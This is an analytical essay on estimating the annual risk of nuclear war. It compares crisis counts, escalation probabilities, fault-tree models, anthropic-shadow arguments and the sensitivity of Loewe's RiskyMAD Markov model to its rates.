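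*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start and sorts the largest list of nuclear incidents, 60 since 1945, among them. The list includes no incident in which a proxy war, fought by allies of the nuclear powers, threatened to escalate against everyone's wishes, and none in which a weapon nearly exploded by accident on foreign soil. For each kind, applying the rule of three to 72 years without an incident gives an upper bound of about 4% a year on the rate.

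*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a count is zero, reviewers ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. The length of time is easy to establish here, but Baum and colleagues did not try to find every incident. Their count of zero for foreign soil also depends on how they classified the incidents they had. They counted the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber near Thule as an accident on home soil, although Thule is in Greenland, which is Danish. Reclassifying that crash as foreign would raise the upper limit for foreign soil from 4.2% to 6.6% a year.

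### RiskyMAD's four crises

Loewe counts an incident as a crisis if someone in command of nuclear weapons had to decide whether to launch them, or if a weapon came close to exploding. His main examples are the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that November which Soviet leaders saw as possible cover for a real attack. He adds three more. In 1961 a bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a Soviet attack. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile.

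The rocket incident is outside Loewe's forty-year period, 1949 to 1989, so five incidents remain. He divides "at least 4" by forty without specifying which four. Using five would give a rate of 0.125 per year, well within the interval for four, so the discrepancy is harmless.

The estimate depends more on whether these incidents are crises of the kind the model describes, in which nuclear war is close for 40 days on average. Goldsboro was a peacetime accident. The training-tape alarm of 1979 was over in minutes. The two incidents of 1983 happened less than two months apart, during one period of tension between the same two sides. If that autumn counts as a single crisis, and the accident and the 1979 alarm are excluded, two crises remain and the rate is 0.05 per year, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.18.

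Loewe gives his estimate as a range, from 0.03 to 0.3 per year. He gives no derivation, but the range is close to the exact interval of 0.027 to 0.256. It covers only the uncertainty from chance, since the interval is calculated by assuming that four is the correct count.

Loewe also calculates a rate for the 77 years from 1949 to 2026, and four crises in that period give 0.05 per year, half the original rate. This calculation adds 37 years but no crises, although he names three later episodes in the same passage: the Norwegian rocket, the Kargil war of 1999 between India and Pakistan, and the tension between Russia and NATO since 2022. The rocket incident fits his definition, since he reports that President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorize a launch. Including it raises the rate to 0.065, and including all three raises it to 0.091, close to the original rate.

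The lower figure is therefore no evidence that crises have become rarer. Even if no crises had occurred since 1989, that would be only weak evidence. If the rate had never changed, the chance that all four would fall in the first 40 of the 77 years is (40/77)⁴, or 7%.

A similar counting question arises at the start of the period. In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves (2019) considers only two crises, Cuba and the false alarm of 1983, and starts his clock at the first. The crisis that sets the starting date cannot also count as an event within the period, because choosing that date guaranteed that the crisis would be included. Graves therefore has one event in the 57 years to 2019, a rate of 0.018 per year, which would have doubled if he had counted both crises.

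### Many mild crises or a few grave ones

Baum and colleagues include a much wider range of incidents than the others do. Of their 60 incidents, 29 involve the deliberate escalation of a war or crisis, and 15 are false alarms. The rest include accidents, attempts by terrorists to obtain nuclear material, and wars or crises that nearly got out of hand. One of the 60 is the Second World War. The other 59 give a rate of 0.82 per year, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.06.

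Many of these incidents never came close to nuclear war. In 1990 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, commissioned a study of using nuclear weapons against the Iraqi army, and later said he was only curious. In 2014 the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Other incidents were more serious than they sound. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Minnesota, the wrong siren went off at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft there nearly took off.

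A looser definition adds mostly mild cases because governments enter safer crises more readily. *How to think about nuclear crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) sorts crises by whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. The safest crises are those that leaders can control and in which neither side has a reason to strike first, such as the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. Governments know that such crises are fairly safe and will enter them even over small stakes, so Bell and Macdonald expect them to be relatively common in datasets. They expect the most dangerous kind to be rare, since a government would risk one only for its most vital interests.

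The table compares the four counts. Its last column gives the escalation probability at which each count would produce a hazard of 1% a year, Hellman's central estimate.

| Count | Crises per year | 95% interval | Escalation probability for a hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues: 59 in 72 years | 0.82 | 0.62 to 1.06 | 1.2% |
| Loewe: 4 in 40 years | 0.10 | 0.027 to 0.256 | 10% |
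| Graves: 1 in 57 years | 0.018 | 0.0004 to 0.098 | 57% |
| Hellman: 1 in 66 years | 0.015 | 0.0004 to 0.084 | 66% |

All four rows imply a mean wait of about a hundred years, but combining the crisis rate from one row with the escalation probability from another can give a badly wrong estimate. Combining the long list's rate with RiskyMAD's one-in-three chance of escalation gives a mean wait of four years. The wait rises to about 5,400 years if Hellman's rate is used with the long list's 1.2% chance of escalation.

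RiskyMAD comes close to this mistake. Its rate is based on a list that includes brief false alarms, but Loewe compares its escalation probability with President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in the Cuban crisis, the gravest case on the list. If one in three is right for crises like Cuba, it should be combined with a rate that counts only crises of that kind. Using Hellman's rate raises the model's mean wait from 30 years to 198.

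Graves avoids the problem by estimating how likely a repeat of each of his two crises would be to end in nuclear war, using a distribution centred on about 44%. It is unclear how he gets an 11% chance of nuclear war within 40 years, because a rate of 1/57 a year multiplied by 44% gives a hazard of 0.78% a year, or a 27% chance over the same period.

A modeller can also split a loose category into steps. In a 2008 model that Baum and colleagues describe, Hellman counted three events that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, a rate of 0.06 per year, and estimated that a third of such events become crises. The product is 0.02 per year, the same as one crisis in fifty years, so the extra step added no information about the total. Baum and colleagues object that Hellman used ranges for the later steps but single numbers for these two, although there could easily have been one such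 event, or five, instead of three. The exact limits for a count of three are wider, at 0.6 and 8.8. Hellman has since merged the two steps into a single crisis rate, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

### Secret incidents and doubtful ones

Governments hide nuclear alarms, so every count is missing some. Americans did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, or until 2002 that a Soviet submarine captain had reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo armed. A French bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon by mistake in 1966, an incident for which Baum and colleagues cite a 2015 newspaper article. After the training-tape alarm of 1979, an American official wrote in a now-declassified memo that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence".

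Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the American incidents than of the others, because the United States is relatively open and well studied. If secrets take decades to emerge, recent years will also look calmer than they were. Their list of 60 also omits some publicly known events, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and the 1999 confrontation between NATO and Russian troops at Pristina airport, both of which are in Hellman's appendices.

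A confidence interval does not account for crises that historians don't know about. If they know of only half the crises, the true rate is probably about twice the estimate, and both limits of the interval should double too. Loewe concludes from the secrecy that his estimate of 0.1 is "almost certainly a lower bound". That is reasonable for the crisis rate, but the hazard of catastrophe is not necessarily higher too. Every hidden crisis that comes to light also ended without catastrophe, so it lowers the estimated chance of escalation.

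Other errors inflate the count. People judge afterwards whether an incident was a near miss, often from a few memories. One officer from the Soviet submarine later said that the crew were never close to launching the torpedo intentionally. A former missile operator on Okinawa recalls an order during the Cuban crisis to launch 32 nuclear missiles, but others dispute his account, and the order may never have been given. Hellman quotes both the former defence secretary Robert Gates, who called Able Archer potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War, and the historian Mark Kramer, who dismisses such claims as "a mere myth".

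Experts disagree just as widely about the record as a whole. In a 2014 report for Chatham House, a London think tank, Lewis and colleagues use declassified documents and interviews to identify a series of "disturbing close calls" that they say the world was lucky to survive. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. If he is right, the number of true near misses is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% a year for their rate. Baum and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason for not rating how close each incident came, and they do not estimate a probability of nuclear war.

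### Crises that come in clusters

The exact interval holds only if crises are independent and their rate is constant, and the record suggests that neither is true. Six of the 60 incidents come from the few weeks of the Cuban crisis and its immediate aftermath. If incidents occurred independently at 0.82 per year, a year with six or more would come about once in 5,000 years. Baum and colleagues explain that incidents cluster because high tension makes wars and crises more likely, some kinds of false alarm more frequent, and leaders more likely to believe an alarm and act on it.

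In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean. The numbers of incidents that began in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s are 6, 20, 4, 8, 9 and 4, with a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 36, about four times the mean. Counting the Cuban weeks as one incident reduces the ratio to about two. Some of the remaining excess may reflect how thoroughly historians have studied the 1960s. As a rule of thumb, an interval widens by the square root of this ratio, so a ratio of four widens the range for the long list from 0.62 to 1.06 per year to roughly 0.4 to 1.3.

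Clustering adds more uncertainty to a rate estimated from a short list of events than to one estimated from a long list. If Loewe's four incidents were really two pairs, each the product of one period of tension, the estimate would still be 0.1 incidents per year, but it would rest on two independent events instead of four. Assuming every cluster contains two incidents, the interval would widen from 0.027–0.256 to 0.012–0.36, and its upper limit would be thirty times its lower limit instead of nine.

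If a chain has a single crisis state, it is better to count each whole episode as one crisis. The incidents involving the bear, the submarine and the supposed order on Okinawa all belong to one visit to that state, the Cuban crisis, and the escalation probability for that crisis includes the chance that any of them would have started a war. A modeller who counts them as separate crises, and gives each a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, counts the same risk several times.

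## How often a crisis becomes a catastrophe

Counting past crises gives a rough crisis rate. The escalation probability q, the chance that one crisis ends in catastrophe, cannot be usefully estimated this way because no nuclear crisis has ended in nuclear war. Dividing zero wars by four crises gives zero, which would imply that no future crisis could end in nuclear war. Analysts have instead relied on the judgement of people who lived through a crisis, accidents that went part of the way to war, and models of what happens during a crisis.

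### Odds from participants and from theory

Hellman collects estimates of the danger from American officials who managed the Cuban missile crisis, and they differ widely. Douglas Dillon, a member of the group that advised President Kennedy, said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Kennedy, according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, thought the odds of war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". At Hellman's rate of one such crisis in 66 years, the mean wait for a war is 132 to 198 years with Kennedy's odds and 6,600 years with Bundy's.

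Dillon spoke of a nuclear exchange, but Kennedy spoke of war, which could have begun with an American invasion of Cuba and stayed conventional. Kennedy's odds also varied from day to day. None of the men who gave these estimates knew at the time that Soviet forces had battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. According to Graves, the crisis ended less than 48 hours before a planned invasion, and Fidel Castro told the former defence secretary Robert McNamara in 1992 that an invasion would have led to the use of those weapons. Hellman concludes that estimates from 1962 need revising because of such discoveries.

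The peaceful outcome doesn't show whether Bundy or Kennedy was right. Bundy expected peace, and Kennedy's odds also made it at least as likely as war. Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of forecasts whether it rains about 30% of the time when they give a 30% chance of rain, but nobody has that kind of practice with nuclear crises.

Graves nevertheless uses a fairly narrow distribution for q, with an 80% chance that q lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Observing eighteen crises, eight of which ended in war, would give a distribution about that narrow, but he considers two crises, neither of which ended in war. He reasonably answers critics who call this speculation by saying that people who refuse to speculate behave as if the probability were negligible, which is also speculation.

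Loewe derives RiskyMAD's one-in-three chance that a crisis becomes a catastrophe from a theory of how complex systems fail. In this theory, a crisis can end in three ways. Calm returns if leaders over-simplify the crisis, for example by dismissing it as a misunderstanding, or if they over-complicate it by adding layers of diplomatic work-arounds. Catastrophe follows if someone over-reaches and goes past the point of no return. Loewe gives each of the three endings a rate of 3 per year, so the de-escalation rate is 6 and the escalation rate is 3.

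He admits that the equal weighting is "a modeling assumption, not a derived result". The assumption is also fragile, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. By the same reasoning, listing only war and no war would give one half, while splitting the diplomatic work-arounds into three kinds would make five endings and give one fifth.

Loewe points out that one in three is at the lower end of Kennedy's range. He first says that this does not corroborate his value, but in his list of the model's weaknesses he says that it does. The comparison is loose because Kennedy was talking about war, while Loewe's catastrophe is a nuclear winter. Some of the wars Kennedy feared would not have caused a nuclear winter, so his odds for one should have been lower.

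### Accident chains

Hellman's main method comes from engineering, where analysts estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by studying the ones that nearly did. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash a tyre burst after striking debris on the runway, the burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought down the aircraft. The yearly rate of crashes from this accident chain is

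rate of tyre bursts × chance of a ruptured tank × chance of fire × chance that the fire is fatal,

where each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. Before the crash, engineers could already count the first two steps. Concorde's tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of the subsonic fleet, and more than 10% of the failures pierced a fuel tank. For the last two steps they could have used data on fires in other aircraft. A record of no fatal crashes was compatible with clear evidence of danger.

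Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to the toss of a coin that has so far always landed on tails. In his image, the coin teetered on its edge in 1962, and a toss like that is more informative than one that falls flat. A crisis may contain several accident chains. If they are independent and have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

One chain of events that could have turned the Cuban crisis into a nuclear war began on a Soviet submarine, whose captain reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo armed. Hellman considers about 25% a reasonable chance that the torpedo would have been used, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. In Loewe's version, two of three officers voted to launch, and all three had to agree. If each had an independent two-in-three chance of agreeing, the chance of a launch was (2/3)³, or about 30%. Both estimates are based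 on the opinions of a few men on one day. Even if used, the torpedo might not have led to a general nuclear war. If the chance that it would was one half, Hellman's 25% becomes a 12.5% chance of war. A second chain with a 20% chance of war, perhaps through an invasion of Cuba, would bring q for the whole crisis to 30%.

Hellman suggests using war games and failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War, as evidence about the steps that nobody has yet reached. In 2018 the general in charge of American nuclear forces described a war game that ended "with global nuclear war". These substitutes are weaker than the ones available for Concorde, because leaking fuel burns in much the same way under any aircraft, but players in a war game know that nobody will die. Hellman acknowledges that the method fits machines better. A cooling pump either works or fails,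 whereas crises vary in degree and depend heavily on people.

### Hellman's 1% a year

Hellman's estimate of 1% a year is the midpoint, on a scale of powers of ten, between 10%, which the long peace makes improbable, and 0.1%, which he rejects as too low. He did not get it by multiplying the probabilities along such chains.

The lower bound of 0.1% a year implies a value for q. With Hellman's fifteen major crises in a thousand years, it means that one in fifteen, or about 7%, ends in war. Hellman thinks that the events of 1962 justify a higher value. With Bundy's one in 100, however, the chance of any war in fifteen such crises would be only 14%, and the hazard would be 0.015% a year, which is below the bound. Even if both bounds are right, the hazard could be near either end of the range, at 0.2% or 5% for example, as well as in the middle.

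If major crises were the only source of risk, a hazard of 1% a year would require a q of about two thirds. That is above Kennedy's upper figure and above the range of 0.01 to 0.5 that Hellman used in 2008. A q of 0.5 would give a hazard of 0.76% a year.

Lesser crises could make up the difference. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a debate with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, Hellman expects about a hundred lesser crises like the Russo-Georgian war of 2008 and roughly ten major ones like Cuba every thousand years. A hazard of 1% a year corresponds to ten wars in that time, assuming the danger continues after each war. If a third of the ten major crises ended in war, q for each lesser crisis would have to be nearly 7% to reach that total. With fifteen major crises at even odds, 2.5% would be enough. The first figure seems high for a crisis like the one in Georgia,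 where American and Russian forces never fought each other. The second is easier to believe, but it relies on Kennedy's most pessimistic estimate for Cuba.

Cerf thinks the exercise is unnecessary. He argues that people can twist numbers to support any conclusion, and that luck has averted disaster often enough to show that the risk is unacceptable. Hellman replies that without numbers one can't decide between McNamara, who said that relying on these weapons indefinitely "will destroy nations", and another former defence secretary, James Schlesinger, who expected to need them "more or less in perpetuity".

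### False alarms inside a crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled in detail how a false alarm could start a war by leading a government to launch its missiles in the belief that it was under attack. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they were prepared to launch on warning, before any missile had landed, and they saw evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. Using American data on false alarms, they estimated that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50% of lengthy crises.

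This estimate is a 50% chance of an alarm in a thirty-day crisis, although *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) describes it as the chance of nuclear war. The value of q also depends on whether the leader who receives the alarm launches. If the leader would launch one time in ten, q from this route would be about 5%.

The chance of a severe alarm also depends on how long the crisis lasts. If alarms come at a constant rate, a 50% chance of at least one severe alarm in thirty days means a hazard of 8.4 per year of crisis. A thirteen-day crisis then has a 26% chance of at least one. RiskyMAD's escalation rate of 3 per year would follow if leaders launched after a little more than a third of these alarms.

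Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, extended the analysis to peacetime and added an estimate of how often crises occur. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where several conditions must all hold, the tree joins them with AND, and one multiplies their probabilities. Where any of several events is enough, it joins them with OR, and one adds their rates. Each type of false alarm arrives as a Poisson process, and the hazard of mistaken nuclear war is

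sum over types of alarm (rate of the alarm × product of the probabilities of the conditions it needs).

The conditions follow American procedure. When a satellite or radar detects a possible missile, officers hold a first conference to examine the warning. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second kind of sensor confirms the warning, they hold a threat conference. There were either none or two of these in each of those years. If the warning still looks convincing, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. No false alarm is known to have reached that stage in the United States. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures are similar, and count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the one time an alarm reached a leader.

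During a crisis the model requires less evidence. A single report that officers can't explain in time may be enough to put the decision before a leader. If explaining a report takes y minutes on average, and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance that the report is still unexplained at the deadline is

e^(−w/y).

In a supplement to the paper, Barrett and colleagues give 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. American leaders in a crisis most likely have about 20 minutes to decide if the missile seems to come from Russian territory, but only 3.25 minutes if it seems to come from a submarine near the coast. The chance that a report is still unexplained when that time runs out is therefore about 0.3% in the first case and 40% in the second. Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine attack have practically no time to decide.

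The model therefore gives a reason to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast. If both countries did so, the median estimate of the risk during crises would fall from 0.3% to 0.03% a year. Estimating q by judgement alone could not have shown how much this would help.

The paper gives results for a "Danger Calm" case, in which a false alarm can start a war at any time, and a "Safe Calm" case, in which leaders believe an alarm only during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, so the result for each case is a distribution of annual probabilities.

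| Annual probability of mistaken nuclear war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

On average, about half of the risk in the Danger Calm case arises in ordinary peacetime. Adding a direct route from calm to catastrophe to RiskyMAD, at a rate of 0.01 per year (the difference between the two means), would shorten the mean wait from 30 years to 23.

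Barrett and colleagues do not report a value of q, but the Safe Calm results imply one. Their crisis rate ranges from 0 to 0.06 per year, with a most likely value of 0.02, taken from Hellman's earlier work, and a mean of 0.027. Dividing the mean risk of 1% a year by the mean crisis rate gives a q of roughly 0.4, which is within Kennedy's range.

That agreement is limited evidence for the model, which depends on the probability that a leader would launch after a serious false alarm during a crisis. No historical case exists from which to estimate this probability, so the supplement treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with an average of one half. For alarms in calm periods, it uses one case, the Norwegian rocket, which lowers the average to one third. The fault tree replaces much of the guesswork about q with data on sensors and decision times, but the probability that a frightened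 leader would launch is still a guess.

Other inputs are old or probably too high. The alarm rates date from 1977 to 1983, and the American military has released no figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues suspect that Hellman's crisis rate, which comes mostly from the Cold War, is too high for today. But they also leave out many possible ways for the system to fail. They note that their median of 0.9% in the Danger Calm case is close to Hellman's 1%, but his estimate includes deliberate wars and theirs does not. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues use Hellman's crisis rate.

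### What survival says about q

Every crisis so far has ended peacefully, which is also evidence about q. If n crises are independent and each escalates with probability q, the chance that none escalates is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the Cuban missile crisis alone, for Loewe's four crises, and for the 59 post-war incidents on Baum and colleagues' long list.

| Escalation probability | Survive 1 crisis | Survive 4 crises | Survive 59 incidents |
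|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 0.2% |
| One in three | 67% | 20% | practically 0 |
| One half | 50% | 6% | practically 0 |

Surviving four crises is 3.3 times as likely if q is one in ten as if q is one in three. Someone who thought the two values equally probable beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of 77%. This evidence is useful but far from decisive, because the chance of surviving all four is still about one in five if q is one in three. The 59 incidents, by contrast, rule out one in three as an average for crises under that loose definition.

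To turn survival into an estimate, one has to say what seemed plausible before the crises. Barrett and colleagues start with every value of a probability equally likely. After n crises without a war, the density of q is then

(n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ,

and its mean is 1/(n + 2). Before any crisis the mean is one half. Surviving Cuba alone brings it down to one third, which happens to be RiskyMAD's value, but surviving Loewe's four crises brings it down to one sixth. With q at one sixth and his other assumptions unchanged, the model's mean wait would be about 60 years instead of 30.

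Lundgren starts instead from the participants' odds, averaging the midpoint of Kennedy's range, 41.7%, with Bundy's 1% to get 21.3%. He assumes that a nuclear war over Cuba would have required a major military provocation, such as an invasion, and that any such provocation had an even chance of leading to nuclear war. The prior chance of a provocation was therefore 42.7%. Lundgren represents this by a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 0.5 and 0.672. (He prints them in the opposite order, but only this order gives his results.) Observing a crisis without a provocation adds 1 to the second parameter, so the chance of a provocation falls to 0.5/2.172, or 23%, and the chance of nuclear war to half of that, 11.5%.

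He assumes that the other crises of the Cold War together carried as much risk as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Since the world survived those too, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe from one crisis like Cuba falls further, to 7.5%. The result depends a good deal on how he describes the danger. If the risk came from many small provocations, such as the naval blockade and the shooting down of an American spy plane, the total risk from Cuba and the other crises is 19.7% instead of 14.3%.

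These figures cover only deliberate escalation. Lundgren adds a separate risk that one side would mistake an accident or false alarm for an attack, which brings the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis to 14.1%. For a similar crisis after about 1976, when both sides were under more pressure to launch on warning, he estimates 36.9%. On his estimates, changes in weapons and warning systems could more than double q.

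Lundgren estimates that crises and mishaps together carried a 44.3% chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. The total rises to 60.9%, or 2.1% a year, when he also accounts for the possibility of more or fewer crises than there were, and of a large conventional war turning nuclear.

Much of the mishap estimate depends on one incident. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm, without hard evidence that it was one. Lundgren counts this as the only mishap that the Soviet or American system really mistook for an attack. Leaving it out lowers the mishap risk for the Cold War from 34.9% to 14.6%. Halving or doubling seven inputs, all in the same direction, changes his 44.3% estimate to between 7.3% and 91.2%.

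Years without a catastrophe are evidence about the crisis rate and q together. Loewe runs his model with crisis rates of 0.3 (pessimistic), 0.1 (base) and 0.03 per year, keeping q at one third. The chance of no catastrophe in the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 is then about 0.05%, 8% and 46%, respectively. The record is therefore strong evidence against the pessimistic scenario, at least if its rates have been constant. It does not rule out the base scenario, though such a record would be unlikely under it. The 8% is lower than the 20% chance of surviving four crises because a rate of 0.1 per year would produce nearly eight crises in 77 years.

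The same check gives weaker evidence against the estimates of Barrett and colleagues, who count only the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the warning systems in their model were in use. A hazard above about 8% a year would have left less than a 5% chance of peace over those years, and both of their means are far below 8%. Graves rejects even the top of their range, 7% a year, because it would have left less than a 1% chance of peace over 70 years. But over the 37 years to which their model applies, the chance would have been about 7%.

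### Can survivors learn from having survived?

All of these tests face an objection. If a crisis had destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to count crises, so anyone counting them is certain to find that humanity survived every one. On this view, survival is not evidence about whether q is high or low.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the objection a mathematical form. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives the catastrophe if it happens. (Q is unrelated to the escalation probability q.) By Bayes's rule, the probability that survivors should give to a catastrophe in their own past is

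PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

This is smaller than P by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. If an event has an even chance of happening and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it, survivors who estimate its probability from their own history will get a figure that is too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

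Their article lists nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence but is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If their conclusion applied to nuclear crises, four crises ending peacefully would no longer favour a q of one in ten over one in three, and Hellman would lose his reason for ruling out 10% a year.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument even for events that nobody could survive. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors are bound to find no fatal disaster in their past. But the fact that they are there at all is also evidence, and it favours a low risk. In the case of nuclear crises, suppose that any war would have killed everyone. The chance that people are still alive after n crises is (1 − q)ⁿ. Given that they are alive, the chance that they find no war in their history is 1. The chance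 of both together is

(1 − q)ⁿ × 1,

which is the formula behind the table above. The objection looks only at the second factor and forgets the first.

Thomas compares the survivors with an observer on Mars, whose own existence is never at risk. If she watched the Earth pass through many dangerous periods unharmed, she would conclude that the danger was probably small, and Thomas argues that people on Earth should conclude the same from that record. He contrasts the survivors with a fisherwoman whose net has six-inch holes. She can't learn anything about small fish from her catch of large ones, because she would have had the same net however many small fish the pond contained. The survivors, however, would probably not have existed if the risk had been high.

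Some people do not accept that one's own existence can count as evidence in this way. Tegmark and Bostrom, in an earlier article that Thomas quotes, argue that observers would find themselves in a lucky situation no matter how often planets like theirs were sterilized. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, agrees with Thomas that the simple use of historical frequencies is probably sound, but acknowledges that many able people disagree.

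The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for an event that would kill everyone, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record what had happened. Loewe says his Dead state does not mean that every human dies. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, and the war had a 50% chance of happening, the ratio of Ćirković and colleagues would be only 1.06. A defender of the objection might count people instead of worlds. Lundgren considers a nuclear winter that kills 80% of the population, and setting Q at 0.2 to match would raise the ratio to 3. But this version also leaves out the evidence that, according to Thomas, cancels the effect.

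A commenter on another forum post, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, also finds the objection weak for nuclear weapons, because few if any past events came close to causing total extinction. The commenter defends part of it by arguing that people in a much more dangerous world would have seen much the same history as ours, so past escapes are weak evidence about new kinds of catastrophe. That may be a good reason for caution about dangers with no track record, but nuclear crises have had one since the Cold War.

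## How much the answer moves when the rates change

Loewe's count of four crises is compatible with crisis rates that differ by a factor of nine, and the men who managed the Cuban missile crisis put the chance of war at between one in a hundred and one half. How much this uncertainty affects the answer depends on how sensitive the answer is to each rate, which one can calculate exactly for a model as small as RiskyMAD. It also depends on whether the answer is a mean waiting time or the chance of catastrophe within a given period.

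### Elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in one input, while the other inputs stay the same. For the mean wait T and the crisis rate a, it is

(a/T) × dT/da,

which is also the derivative of ln T with respect to ln a. The mean wait in RiskyMAD can be written as a single fraction,

T = (a + b + c)/(ac),

so that ln T = ln(a + b + c) − ln a − ln c. Differentiating gives one elasticity for each rate:

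- crisis rate: a/(a + b + c) − 1 = 0.1/9.1 − 1 = −0.99
- de-escalation rate: b/(a + b + c) = 6/9.1 = +0.66
- escalation rate: c/(a + b + c) − 1 = 3/9.1 − 1 = −0.67

A 1% rise in the crisis rate therefore shortens the mean wait of 30.3 years by 0.99%, or about 110 days.

The three elasticities add up to −1 because raising every rate by 1% speeds up the whole process by 1%, which shortens every expected wait by about 1%. The elasticities with respect to all the rates sum to −1 in any continuous-time Markov chain, so the sum is a useful check on computed values.

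Elasticities describe small changes and are only a rough guide to large ones. Doubling the crisis rate almost halves the mean wait, from 30.3 to 15.3 years. Doubling the escalation rate cuts it only to 20.2 years, because the chance that a crisis ends in catastrophe rises from one third to one half rather than doubling. Doubling the de-escalation rate lengthens the wait to 50.3 years.

The elasticities for the two exit rates are close to 1 − q and −(1 − q), where q is the escalation probability. If one crisis in ten escalates, they are +0.90 and −0.90. If nearly every crisis escalates, both are close to zero, so slightly faster de-escalation barely changes the expected time to a first catastrophe.

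Elasticities also don't measure how uncertain each input is. The crisis rate and q have almost the same elasticity, but q is much more uncertain. With q fixed at one third, the 95% interval for Loewe's crisis rate gives mean waits from 12 to 111 years. With the crisis rate fixed at 0.1, moving q from Bundy's one in a hundred to Kennedy's one half cuts the mean wait from 1,011 years to 20.

### Does the length of a crisis matter?

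A crisis is easier to picture in terms of its average length, D = 1/(b + c), and its chance of escalating than in terms of two exit rates. Written this way, the mean wait is

T = (1/a + D)/q.

The elasticity for q is now exactly −1, and the elasticity for D is only +0.01, because 40 days is short compared with ten years of calm. If crises lasted 13 days on average, as the Cuban missile crisis did, and q stayed at one third, the mean wait would fall by less than three months.

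This assumes that a long crisis is no more likely to escalate than a short one. But danger may build up with every day of a crisis, as it does if the main threat is a false alarm. In that case the escalation rate c stays at 3 per year, and a shorter crisis has less time to escalate. Shortening the average crisis to 13 days then lowers q from 33% to 11% and raises the mean wait from 30 to 94 years. The elasticity for D becomes −0.99, the same as for the crisis rate. A hotline that only helped leaders end crises sooner would be useless under the first assumption, but under the second, halving the length of crises would lengthen the mean wait exactly as much as halving their number.

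Experts disagree on how long crises would last. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, asked 36 experts how likely various hypothetical crises were to escalate. The nuclear specialists generally expected events to move quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their estimates. The professional forecasters mostly expected slower events and said such a limit would have lowered theirs.

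### Twelve versions of RiskyMAD

Loewe runs his model with three crisis rates and, separately, considers four values of the escalation probability q, which combine to give twelve cases. He changes q by keeping the escalation rate at 3 per year and adjusting the de-escalation rate, so the average crisis also gets shorter as q falls, from 61 days at q = 0.5 to 12 days at q = 0.1. The table gives the exact mean and then median wait, in years, for a world that starts in calm.

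| Crises per year | q = 1/10 | q = 1/5 | q = 1/3 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 334 / 231 | 167 / 116 | 100 / 70 | 67 / 46 |
| 0.1 | 100 / 70 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 21 | 20 / 14 |
| 0.3 | 34 / 23 | 17 / 12 | 10 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

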